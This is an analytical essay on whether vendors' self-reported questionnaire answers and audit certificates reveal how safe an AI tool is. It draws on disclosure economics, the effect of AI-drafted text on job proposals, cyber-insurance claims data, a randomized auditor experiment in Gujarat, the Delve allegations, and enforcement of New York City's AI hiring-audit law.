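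Some managers avoided the form. The 2006 rule exempted funds that locked up investors' money for at least two years, and Brown and colleagues report that managers lengthened their lock-ups to escape it. Their investors got no disclosure and had to wait longer to withdraw their money. The SEC forced Madoff to register in 2006, but he continued his fraud for two more years. The SEC unit responsible for examining investment advisers did not examine him in that time.

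## When does a good answer stop being a sign of good practice?

Economists have studied when a buyer can learn from what a seller says about itself. Much depends on whether the buyer can check the claim and how easily a bad firm can imitate a good firm's answer. Language models have made such answers much easier to imitate.

### When silence is bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller with a box of apples. The buyer can see that the box holds at most 100. The seller knows how many apples are in it and may withhold the number but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has no apples. Sellers therefore do best to state the true number.

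Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose three vendors sell dosing tools, and a laboratory has found that vendor A's monitoring catches 90% of dangerous doses, B's catches 40% and C's catches 20%. The hospital knows the three figures but not which vendor each belongs to. It can check any result a vendor reports, and it will pay a vendor $1,000 for each percentage point of dangerous doses it expects that vendor's monitoring to catch.

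| Silent vendors | Average result | Price for a silent vendor | Who gains by speaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | $50,000 | A, which gets $90,000 |
| B and C | 30% | $30,000 | B, which gets $40,000 |
| C | 20% | $20,000 | Nobody |

At first B is better off not disclosing its result, because the hospital gives it some of the credit for A's result. Once A discloses, B has to disclose too, and the hospital can then work out C's result without hearing from C. The hospital learns all three results even though no law requires disclosure.

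*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman with many pieces of data. The buyer adopts "a strategy of extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

### What stops the unravelling

The argument holds only if the vendor knows its own result and the hospital knows that it does. Suppose instead that there are many vendors, with equal numbers catching 90%, 40% and 20%, but half of each kind have never tested their monitoring. A silent vendor might now be a good one that has no result to disclose. Tested vendors at 90% still disclose their results, but the average silent vendor catches 42%, so a tested vendor at 40% earns more by staying silent. The hospital can't tell these mediocre vendors from those that never tested, and a vendor that expects a poor result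 has little reason to run the test. Milgrom suggested modelling a buyer who can't tell how much data the salesman has, but left it for later work.

Disclosure may also be expensive. If proving a result costs $15,000 in audit fees or lost trade secrets, B in the original example would keep only $25,000 by disclosing, less than the $30,000 it gets by staying silent, so only A would disclose.

Buyers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An AI vendor with 50 test results and room for five would send its best five. A questionnaire has an advantage over marketing material here, because the buyer chooses the questions. The advantage is smaller for a question as broad as "Describe your testing".

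Finally, the vendor has to lose something by not answering. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist, but only because suspicious customers offer less money. If a hospital pays the list price whatever the answers, the vendor has no reason to give any. ProcessUnity (2026), which sells software for managing vendors, reports that 27% of vendors never respond to assessments. Some may be too small to answer every form and others too dominant to bother, so a customer who assumed the worst of all of them could be wrong about some. Among the investigated hedge funds, refusing to answer a question did not predict failure. The Future of Life Institute penalises silence directly by giving AI developers credit for answering its survey, although this rewards them for replying rather than for their practices.

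### Answers that nobody can check

Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague for anyone to verify. A questionnaire answer such as "Our monitoring is robust" is much closer to the doctor's claim.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it takes no money or effort and nobody can check it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, and nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. A hospital can usually believe a vendor that says its tool won't work with the hospital's records system, because both would regret the sale. It has much less reason to believe a vendor that says it monitors for dangerous doses. If that answer wins trust and takes no money or effort to give, safe and unsafe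 vendors will both give it. The hospital then learns nothing from the answer and still knows only the base rate of safe vendors.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analysed the cases in between and showed that the better-informed side reveals only a broad range. Suppose vendors' safety runs evenly from 0 to 100, and each vendor wants the hospital to rate it 10 points too high but no higher, perhaps because the hospital would otherwise rely on the tool too heavily and complain later. Vendors above 30 can credibly answer "good" and vendors below 30 "weak", which the hospital reads as about 65 and 15. A vendor at exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the answers, while safer vendors prefer "good" and less safe ones prefer "weak".

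The hospital would learn nothing more from these vendors by offering more than two levels of maturity, such as five, because they would choose levels that were too high. If they wanted ratings 25 or more points too high, the hospital would learn nothing even from the two-level answer.

Real questionnaires are rarely pure cheap talk or perfectly verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two kinds of model as "extremes in a continuum of possibilities". Form ADV is near the verifiable end, and a private form that a hospital files without checking is near the other. The threat of a check doesn't guarantee honesty, since investigated hedge fund managers still made false statements.

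Grossman also suggests that buyers can use warranties to judge quality that nobody can verify. A car buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns. If the warranty offers less than full cover, buyers should suspect the car is badly built. Similarly, a hospital might learn more from a dosing vendor's refusal to pay for harm from wrong doses than from the vendor's description of its monitoring. This works only if the hospital notices the wrong doses and can trace them to the tool, and if the vendor could afford to pay.

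### When firms differ in their skill at answering

Some firms are also better at answering questionnaires. Polish is anything that makes an answer look better without making the practice safer, such as confident wording, familiar terms from a standard or a well-chosen attachment. An excellent answer may reflect good practice, polish or both.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action and their gaming ability. Natural action is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and gaming ability is how easily they can improve on that for an audience. As the stakes rise, their behavior reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

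A simple sum illustrates the problem, although it isn't Frankel and Kartik's own model:

score = safety + polish

If safety and polish are independent, the correlation between score and safety is

1 / √(1 + variance of polish / variance of safety)

When safety and polish have equal variance, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. When the variance of polish is four times that of safety, the correlation drops to 1/√5, or about 0.45. Suppose a hospital compares two randomly chosen vendors and picks the one with the higher score. If safety and polish both follow a bell curve, the hospital picks the safer vendor about 75% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin.

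Only differences in polish do this damage. If every vendor's polish added exactly 10 points, the ranking would stay the same.

The link with the stakes is clearer in a follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, by Frankel and Kartik (2019). They write what the reader sees as

x = η + m × β × γ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is how much weight the reader puts on x, and m reflects the stakes and how easy x is to manipulate. The last term plays the role of polish. If the stakes double and the reader's weight stays the same, everyone's polish doubles and its variance quadruples. This is the change that lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.45 in the simple sum.

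The paper concludes that a reader should rely on manipulable answers less than the data seem to justify. In its numerical example, a reader who keeps adjusting to how people respond ends up giving the answers a weight of 0.68, while the best weight is 0.59. The lower weight gives people less reason to game, so their answers become more truthful, but the correlation between their answers and what they would do without gaming rises only from about 0.83 to 0.86. A single hospital would gain even less, because vendors write for all their customers and won't change their answers for one.

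*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more people see an action can make it less informative for those who already saw it, because the person acting now has more at stake. This is an argument against public registries of vendors' answers. But publication also makes false claims easier to catch, so whether a registry helps overall probably depends on how many false claims outsiders can recognise.

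Some answers are easier to polish than others. A paragraph about safety culture, for instance, is easier to improve by rewriting than the name of an outside tester. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to scores with several components that firms can manipulate to different degrees.

### Answers written by AI

Many vendors keep a library of approved answers or have a specialist team that responds to questionnaires. This saves time, but the answers come less directly from the people who do the work. An answer that an engineer wrote in 2024 may still be in the library after the company has replaced the model.

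Ready-made answers about AI are also available online. The website State of AI offers templates for vendors that build on other companies' models. Its suggested answer to a question about bias and accuracy testing says that the model's provider does the testing and that the vendor has people review AI outputs before they reach the customer. The site calls this an "honest answer template", and it will be accurate for some vendors. But a vendor with no human review can copy the same words, and the hospital will see no difference between the two answers.

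A language model goes further by tailoring the answer to the question and the buyer. Purdue University prefers specific answers to generic ones, which made sense when writing a specific answer usually required someone to think about the product. A model can now describe a plausible failure and a matching safeguard in seconds, whether or not anyone has tested for either.

No study seems to have tested whether AI-drafted questionnaire answers match vendors' real practices better or worse than answers written by people. Ponemon Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026) found that 43% of responses need follow-up or remediation, but it doesn't give a separate figure for AI-drafted ones. Wolters Kluwer (2026), in a commentary on using AI in this work, describes analysts who read "hundreds of questionnaire responses that differ only slightly from one another". Shared templates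 could produce this similarity, but so could vendors actually following the same standard.

Evidence on AI grading is just as scarce. The Cloud Security Alliance already has an AI system score vendors' self-assessments, but there seems to be no published test of whether safer vendors get higher scores. Vendors are also more likely now to reword answers just to raise their score, because they can have a second language model grade each draft before they submit it. AI grading is more promising for finding contradictions between an answer and an attached test report, since better wording won't remove those.

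### What happened to job applications

The closest evidence comes from hiring. On Freelancer.com, workers bid for short online jobs and send each employer a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job description. Before language models were common, tailored proposals reflected effort and predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Employers valued this tailoring, and an increase of one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

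After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

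*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the launch of the same tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. A vendor whose engineers write careful answers could likewise get less credit for them.

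Employers instead paid more attention to workers' reputation scores on the site. Cui and colleagues found no measurable change in overall hiring or job completion, so the damage may have been smaller than the simulation implies. But reputation is an imperfect replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

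AI assistance can sometimes make answers more informative. For *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright ran experiments in hiring and startup investing. When applicants and founders had access to ChatGPT, the accuracy of employers' and investors' choices fell by 4–9%. But accuracy improved for applicants and founders from non-English-speaking countries, plausibly because AI removed differences in English that had little to do with ability. Wright told Columbia Business School that the findings are relevant to nearly any field "where persuasion and expertise intersect", including sales.

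The effect of AI drafting on AI questionnaires therefore depends on how readers judged the answers before. AI drafting should help readers who relied on checkable facts and were distracted by clumsy prose, because it makes the prose more uniform. But if readers relied on detail and relevance as signs of care, it makes careful and careless respondents harder to tell apart. I suspect the second effect is larger for open questions about monitoring and testing, but nobody has measured this.

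### Could polish be a good sign?

Polished answers may indicate competence. A vendor that keeps an accurate answer library, involves its engineers and replies on time may also be better at tracking incidents.

The best evidence for this view comes from a Brazilian national exam that began as a measure of high schools' performance. Federal universities started using it for admissions at different times, so similar students took the same exam with very different amounts at stake. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) found that when the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school students grew by about 10%, as one would expect if wealthier students could afford more preparation. Yet the scores' correlation with staying in college and graduating also rose, by roughly 10–30%.

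Preparation seems to have taught students useful things. Private school students improved across a wide range of skills, particularly those that best predicted success at college. This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's model, in which raising the stakes makes behavior less revealing of what people would do unobserved, but not necessarily of everything else a reader might care about.

The comparison between exams and questionnaires has a serious weakness, because a vendor can buy a polished answer or have a model write it without changing its practices. A student has to sit the exam in person, so preparation has to change what the student can do. The comparison is more convincing for questions that a vendor can answer well only by doing the work, such as a request for the records of its last three incidents.

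Vendors who are better at gaming a questionnaire may also have worse practices. Frankel and Kartik give the example of online sellers who pay for fake reviews and may also cut corners on their products. In the simple sum of safety and polish, when polish has four times the variance of safety, the correlation between score and safety is 0.45 if the two are independent. It rises to 0.76 if polish and safety have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to zero if their correlation is −0.5, which makes the score useless for ranking vendors.

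To settle the question, researchers would need vendors' answers, a record of how each vendor produced them, and an independent test of each vendor's safety. A good experiment would randomly assign vendors to two groups. One group would answer as usual, with response teams and AI tools. In the other, the engineers responsible for each practice would answer the same questions in a live interview, without drafting help. Outside testers who hadn't seen the answers would then examine every product.

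If scores from the interviews matched the test results much better than scores from the normal answers did, polish would be mostly noise. If the normal answers did as well or better, the response team's skill would be a useful sign of safety. About 100 vendors in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.71 from one of 0.45, provided the tests measured safety accurately. With less accurate tests, both correlations would look weaker and the study would need more vendors.

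## Have security questionnaires and audit certificates worked better?

AI buyers took much of their paperwork from cybersecurity. Insurers in that field, unlike AI buyers, have a record of which firms later made a claim. Firms' answers about security are somewhat related to later incidents, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell insurance or security ratings. Many buyers also ask for an outside auditor's report, but an experiment in India suggests that its value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

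### Do answers match later insurance claims?

Marsh McLennan, which owns Marsh, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, has clients complete a questionnaire with hundreds of questions about their security. Marsh says all leading cyber insurers accept the form as an application, so clients have a reason to give the answers insurers like.

For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, analysts compared the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They counted an incident even if the client only notified its insurer and no insured loss followed. By this measure, 9.6% of firms had an incident. For each yes-or-no question, the analysts calculated

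signal strength = incident rate among firms answering "no" / incident rate among firms answering "yes"

The ten strongest questions had signal strengths from 1.56 to 5.58. The table shows four of them. Its last three columns follow from the signal strength, the share of firms answering yes and the overall incident rate, assuming all three figures cover the same firms.

| What the firm reports doing | Firms answering yes | Signal strength | Incident rate, "yes" firms | Incident rate, "no" firms | Share of incidents at "no" firms |
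|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces secure settings on its systems automatically ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 | 8% | 45% | 19% |
| Uses special software to manage administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 | 5% | 11% | 87% |
| Sends staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 9% | 16% | 18% |

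Nearly half of the firms that answered "no" on hardening had an incident. An insurer that turned away these firms, 4% of applicants, would have avoided 19% of the incidents. But a "yes" was weak evidence of safety, since about 8% of the firms that gave it had an incident, compared with 9.6% of all firms. The patching question had a much higher sensitivity, 87%, but only because three-quarters of all firms answered "no", including about 75% of those that had no incident.

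Firms that answered no to the question on hardening had incidents at 4.7 times the average rate. The equivalent figure for the whole Form ADV fraud model was about 5.5, so this one question looks nearly as informative as that model.

The figure of 5.58 is probably too high. Marsh McLennan chose the strongest questions after seeing the claims and didn't test them on new firms, whereas Dimmock and Gerken tested their model that way. Marsh McLennan also doesn't give the number of firms or a margin of error. If the sample had 1,000 firms, the result would depend on about 40 that answered no. It's also unclear whether every firm answered before its incident. A firm that completed the form after an attack might have described controls it had just installed.

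The results for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, were much weaker. Firms that required MFA for all remote access had somewhat fewer incidents than firms that didn't (a signal strength of 1.25). Firms that required it for administrators' accounts, or for their most sensitive systems, had slightly more incidents than firms that didn't (0.85 and 0.84). Only firms that answered "yes" to all three questions had a clearly lower risk, by a factor of about 1.4.

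Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA works only when a firm uses it everywhere. This is plausible, but large firms may both use more MFA and attract more attacks. MFA was also among the three controls that insurers raised most often, so applicants had a strong reason to say they used it even if they didn't. But the other two controls, endpoint detection and the management of administrator rights, had strong signals despite the same incentive, so it can't be the whole explanation.

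Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) later examined how thoroughly firms use each control. Each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection (software that watches for signs of an attack) was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. MFA that resists phishing was associated with a 9% lower chance than other MFA. These differences are modest, but a yes-or-no question would have missed them. For the dosing vendor, the equivalent measure would be the share of recommendations that its monitoring covers.

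Marsh McLennan earns money from insurance and security advice, and it planned to use the 2023 results in a product that estimates clients' losses. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the data are private.

### Ratings that need no answers

Bitsight rates firms' security from what it can observe over the internet, such as outdated software, infected machines and open network ports, so a firm can't improve its rating by rewording a questionnaire answer.

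Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* reports an October 2022 test of these ratings. Analysts matched them with the insurance records of 12,000 organisations from 2018 to 2021, which covered almost 16,000 company-years. They used each organisation's rating at the start of the year, so the ratings preceded the incidents. The incident rate was 2.35%.

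Firms rated 650 to 700 were 1.5 times as likely to have an incident as firms rated 750 or above. Firms rated 500 to 650 were 3.2 times as likely, and firms rated 300 to 500 were 4.8 times as likely. The best-rated firms can't have had a higher incident rate than the average of 2.35% a year, so the rate among the worst-rated was at most 4.8 times that, or about 11%. Most badly rated firms therefore had no recorded incident in a given year.

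These studies covered different firms and counted incidents differently, so they can't show whether ratings work better than questionnaires. Materials from the NAIC (2024), the association of US insurance regulators, list a 2023 study by the insurer At-Bay that used both scans and questionnaires. The fairest test would use both ratings and questionnaires to score the same firms.

Bitsight observes how quickly firms patch known flaws, and of all its measures this had the strongest correlation with incidents. On the questionnaire, firms only state their target time. Oddly, a seven-day target for critical flaws had a weaker signal (1.57) than the same target for less serious ones (2.19). Perhaps the answer partly reflects how careful a firm is in general, since careful firms may be more likely to set a strict target for less serious flaws.

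The evidence on ratings also comes from companies with commercial interests. Bitsight recommends in the same paper that insurers use its measures. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* presents another study with Marsh McLennan, this one of SecurityScorecard's own ratings. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* reports that Bitsight's ratings predicted data breaches, but IHS Markit was promoting its own measures for investors. A more cautious presentation by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2022) reported that insurers had no standard way of classifying claims and that many of the rating factors overlapped. Because of this overlap, a long list of scores may contain less information than it appears to.

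An AI buyer can't simply copy this method, because an internet scan might find an unpatched server at the dosing vendor but can't show whether a pharmacist reads the tool's alerts.

### What happened when an insurer checked one answer?

In March 2022, International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover. ICS's chief executive and a person responsible for its network security signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrative or privileged access, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers issued a policy that took effect in April and, according to Reed Smith (2022), was worth $1 million.

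In May, attackers hit ICS with ransomware. After investigating the attack, Travelers alleged that ICS used MFA only for its firewall, and in July it sued to cancel the policy. In August, both sides asked the court to treat the policy as void from the start (Insurance Journal, 2022), which left ICS with no cover for the attack. Because they agreed, no court ruled on whether ICS's answer was false or meant to mislead. The signatories may have thought that MFA on the firewall was enough to answer yes.

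Travelers had good reason to check this answer earlier. ICS had disclosed a ransomware attack in December 2020 in which the hackers used an administrator's username and password, the kind of attack MFA is largely meant to stop. ICS told the insurer that it had since improved its security. Watching an administrator log in to a server would probably have exposed the gap in minutes.

But an insurer has less need to check answers in advance than a hospital does. It can collect premiums from everyone, investigate only the firms that make a claim, and try to cancel the policy if an answer was false. Unchecked answers may therefore be good enough for insurers. A hospital that discovers a false answer after a patient receives a dangerous dose can't undo the harm by cancelling the contract.

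Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage* describes a similar, earlier dispute in which the insurer Columbia accused Cottage Health, a hospital group, of misstatements in a "Risk Control Self Assessment". One alleged misstatement was Cottage Health's claim that it had replaced factory default settings, which is close to the hardening question that had the strongest signal in Marsh McLennan's data.

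Both disputes began with a loss. False answers at firms that nobody attacked usually stay hidden, so these cases can't show how common false answers are.

### Can buyers trust an auditor that the firm pays?

An outside auditor could check the answer before anything goes wrong, but the firm usually picks and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing this arrangement would make auditors more honest.

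The experiment took place in Gujarat, an Indian state where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

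The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to undergo these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks, without telling the auditor which ones.
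- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors didn't know about the rechecks, so the researchers could compare honesty under the two systems. The percentages below combine estimates from the paper and are approximate.

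| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%. According to the rechecks, 44% of readings at plants that chose their own auditor were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15% as over it, so they caught at most 35% of violations. Under the new system, auditors caught at most 86%.

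The false readings often put plants just below the limit. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of plants in this range, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

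In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when a plant had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

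Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund removed the conflict of interest. A plant could no longer dismiss a strict auditor or make the fee depend on a good result, and an auditor gained nothing from a reputation for leniency. An independent auditor can still be lazy or take a bribe, but the chance of a recheck made both riskier.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Rechecks without random assignment would leave auditors competing to please plants, and a higher fee without rechecks could reward auditors for doing nothing. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Some weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped separately in the second year.

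This is much stronger evidence than the insurance studies provide, because the researchers changed the system at random and measured pollution independently. How much would carry over to AI is less certain. Pollution has legal limits and standard instruments, whereas two competent testers might disagree about how to measure an AI system's safety. AI vendors' customers may also read audit reports carefully, while the Gujarat regulator only skimmed most of the reports it received.

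Still, the usual market for security audits resembles Gujarat's old system. The vendor chooses the auditor, negotiates the price and can switch to another the next year. A large accounting firm has a reputation to protect, which may be why a major auditor was a good sign at hedge funds. A small audit firm that depends on a steady supply of start-up clients has less reputation to lose.

### The accusations against Delve

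Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security certifications quickly. In March 2026, a group of people who had used the service published an anonymous post, *Delve*, under the name DeepDelver, accusing the company of faking compliance. They had become suspicious because of "how little actual work any of us had to perform".

The post drew on a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typo. DevelopmentCorporate summarises more serious accusations that Delve invented evidence for some clients, wrote the auditors' conclusions before clients had supplied any information, and sent the reports to audit firms that approved them without proper checks.

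Delve denies this, saying that it is not an auditor, that it has "never signed an audit report", and that the accusations stem from a cyberattack and misrepresented internal data, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Accorp, one of the audit firms named in the accusations, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to DevelopmentCorporate.

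The similarity of the reports is weak evidence of fraud on its own. SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording, and a typo in a template will appear in every report that uses it. The accusation that conclusions were written before the auditors saw the evidence is much more damaging if true, but a conclusion in a draft may be a placeholder. Settling the question would require the signed reports, the auditors' working papers and access to some clients' systems to check whether the controls existed.

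Several companies distanced themselves from Delve. Inc. reports that some clients announced they were moving to its rivals, and UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split from Y Combinator, its best-known backer. These business decisions don't show that the accusations were true. Analytics Drift reported that no regulator or professional body had taken formal action by April 4, and no court or regulator seems to have published a finding since. WeMoral mentions a class action, but that too is only an accusation until a court decides it.

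If the accusations are true, buyers had little chance of noticing, because each would normally see only one vendor's report. That report might look ordinary until someone compared it with hundreds of others. A professional body that collected reports could easily have made that comparison.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications could face legal liability themselves. In August, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compared problems in the market for SOC 2 reports to the failures that destroyed Enron's auditor. RISCPoint works in security compliance and may gain customers if buyers lose faith in its competitors, so its warning is not independent evidence of how widespread the problem is.

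### What do SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify?

Even an honest audit may not cover what an AI buyer needs to know. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor examines controls that the vendor itself has listed. A Type 1 report covers only the design of those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

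Processing integrity comes closest to covering how an AI system behaves, but the audit still depends on what the vendor has promised. If the vendor promises only that every recommendation will reach the right patient's record, the auditor can test that without checking whether the recommended dose is safe.

ISO/IEC 42001 is specific to AI, but it is a standard for how an organisation is managed. A certified vendor should have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities and review its own performance. The certifier checks that the vendor has these processes and follows them. The standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous recommendations, so that rate could differ widely between certified vendors. STAR for AI Level 2 can build on this certificate, so it has the same limitation.

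| What the hospital wants to know | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Can only authorised staff change the dosing tool? | Usually tested, if the tool is in scope | Not the main focus |
| Has the vendor considered how the tool could harm patients? | Not as a rule | Yes, the vendor must have a process for this |
| Does anyone read the tool's safety alerts? | Only if the vendor lists this as a control | The vendor must monitor the system, but largely decides how |
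| How often does the tool recommend a dangerous dose? | No | No |
| Is the model in use today as safe as the one before it? | At most, that staff approved and tested the change | At most, that the vendor has a process for managing changes |

The scope can also leave out the most important part of the product. SOC 2 allows a vendor to exclude its suppliers' controls, and many vendors do so for cloud providers. If the dosing vendor excludes the company that developed its underlying model, the auditor doesn't examine how that company tests the model. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover only some of a vendor's products or offices. Before relying on the certificate, the hospital should check that the scope statement includes the dosing tool.

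The auditors in Gujarat measured the plants' emissions. A SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly checks whether the company follows its own procedures, which is more like checking that a plant has a filter and a maintenance schedule. Good procedures should make dangerous doses less likely, but the hospital can't estimate from either certificate how many to expect.

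## What has self-reporting revealed about companies that sell or use AI tools?

AI has nothing like the SEC's record of frauds, but in a few cases outsiders have checked what a company said about its own AI. One group of cases comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring and promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The audit shows how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or scores them above the median. The main result for each group is its impact ratio:

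impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio far below 0.8.

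### Most employers posted nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits in late 2023 as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

These findings do not establish that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. A company with nothing on its website may have no such tool, may think its tool is exempt, or may have an audit it has not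 published. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

The researchers also had emails sent to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An investor who asked about Local Law 144 in a questionnaire would probably have received the same answer, and it may have been true every time. HECVAT, the universities' questionnaire, has a similar weakness, since a vendor that says its product has no AI never sees the AI questions. The investor would learn more by asking which hiring software the company uses and what happens to candidates with low scores.

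Some employers probably withheld their audits because the results were poor. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results. Publishing a poor result could help someone sue for discrimination, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Grossman's argument that silence implies bad results fails here because so many of the employers that posted nothing could have an innocent reason.

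The published results are consistent with employers publishing selectively. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students started looking, though it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove selective publication from their data.

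### One problem or 17?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies' posted bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same bias audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

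The difference came from how the two reviewers read the documents. DLA Piper reports that the city agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Someone who only confirmed that each company had posted an audit would miss most of these.

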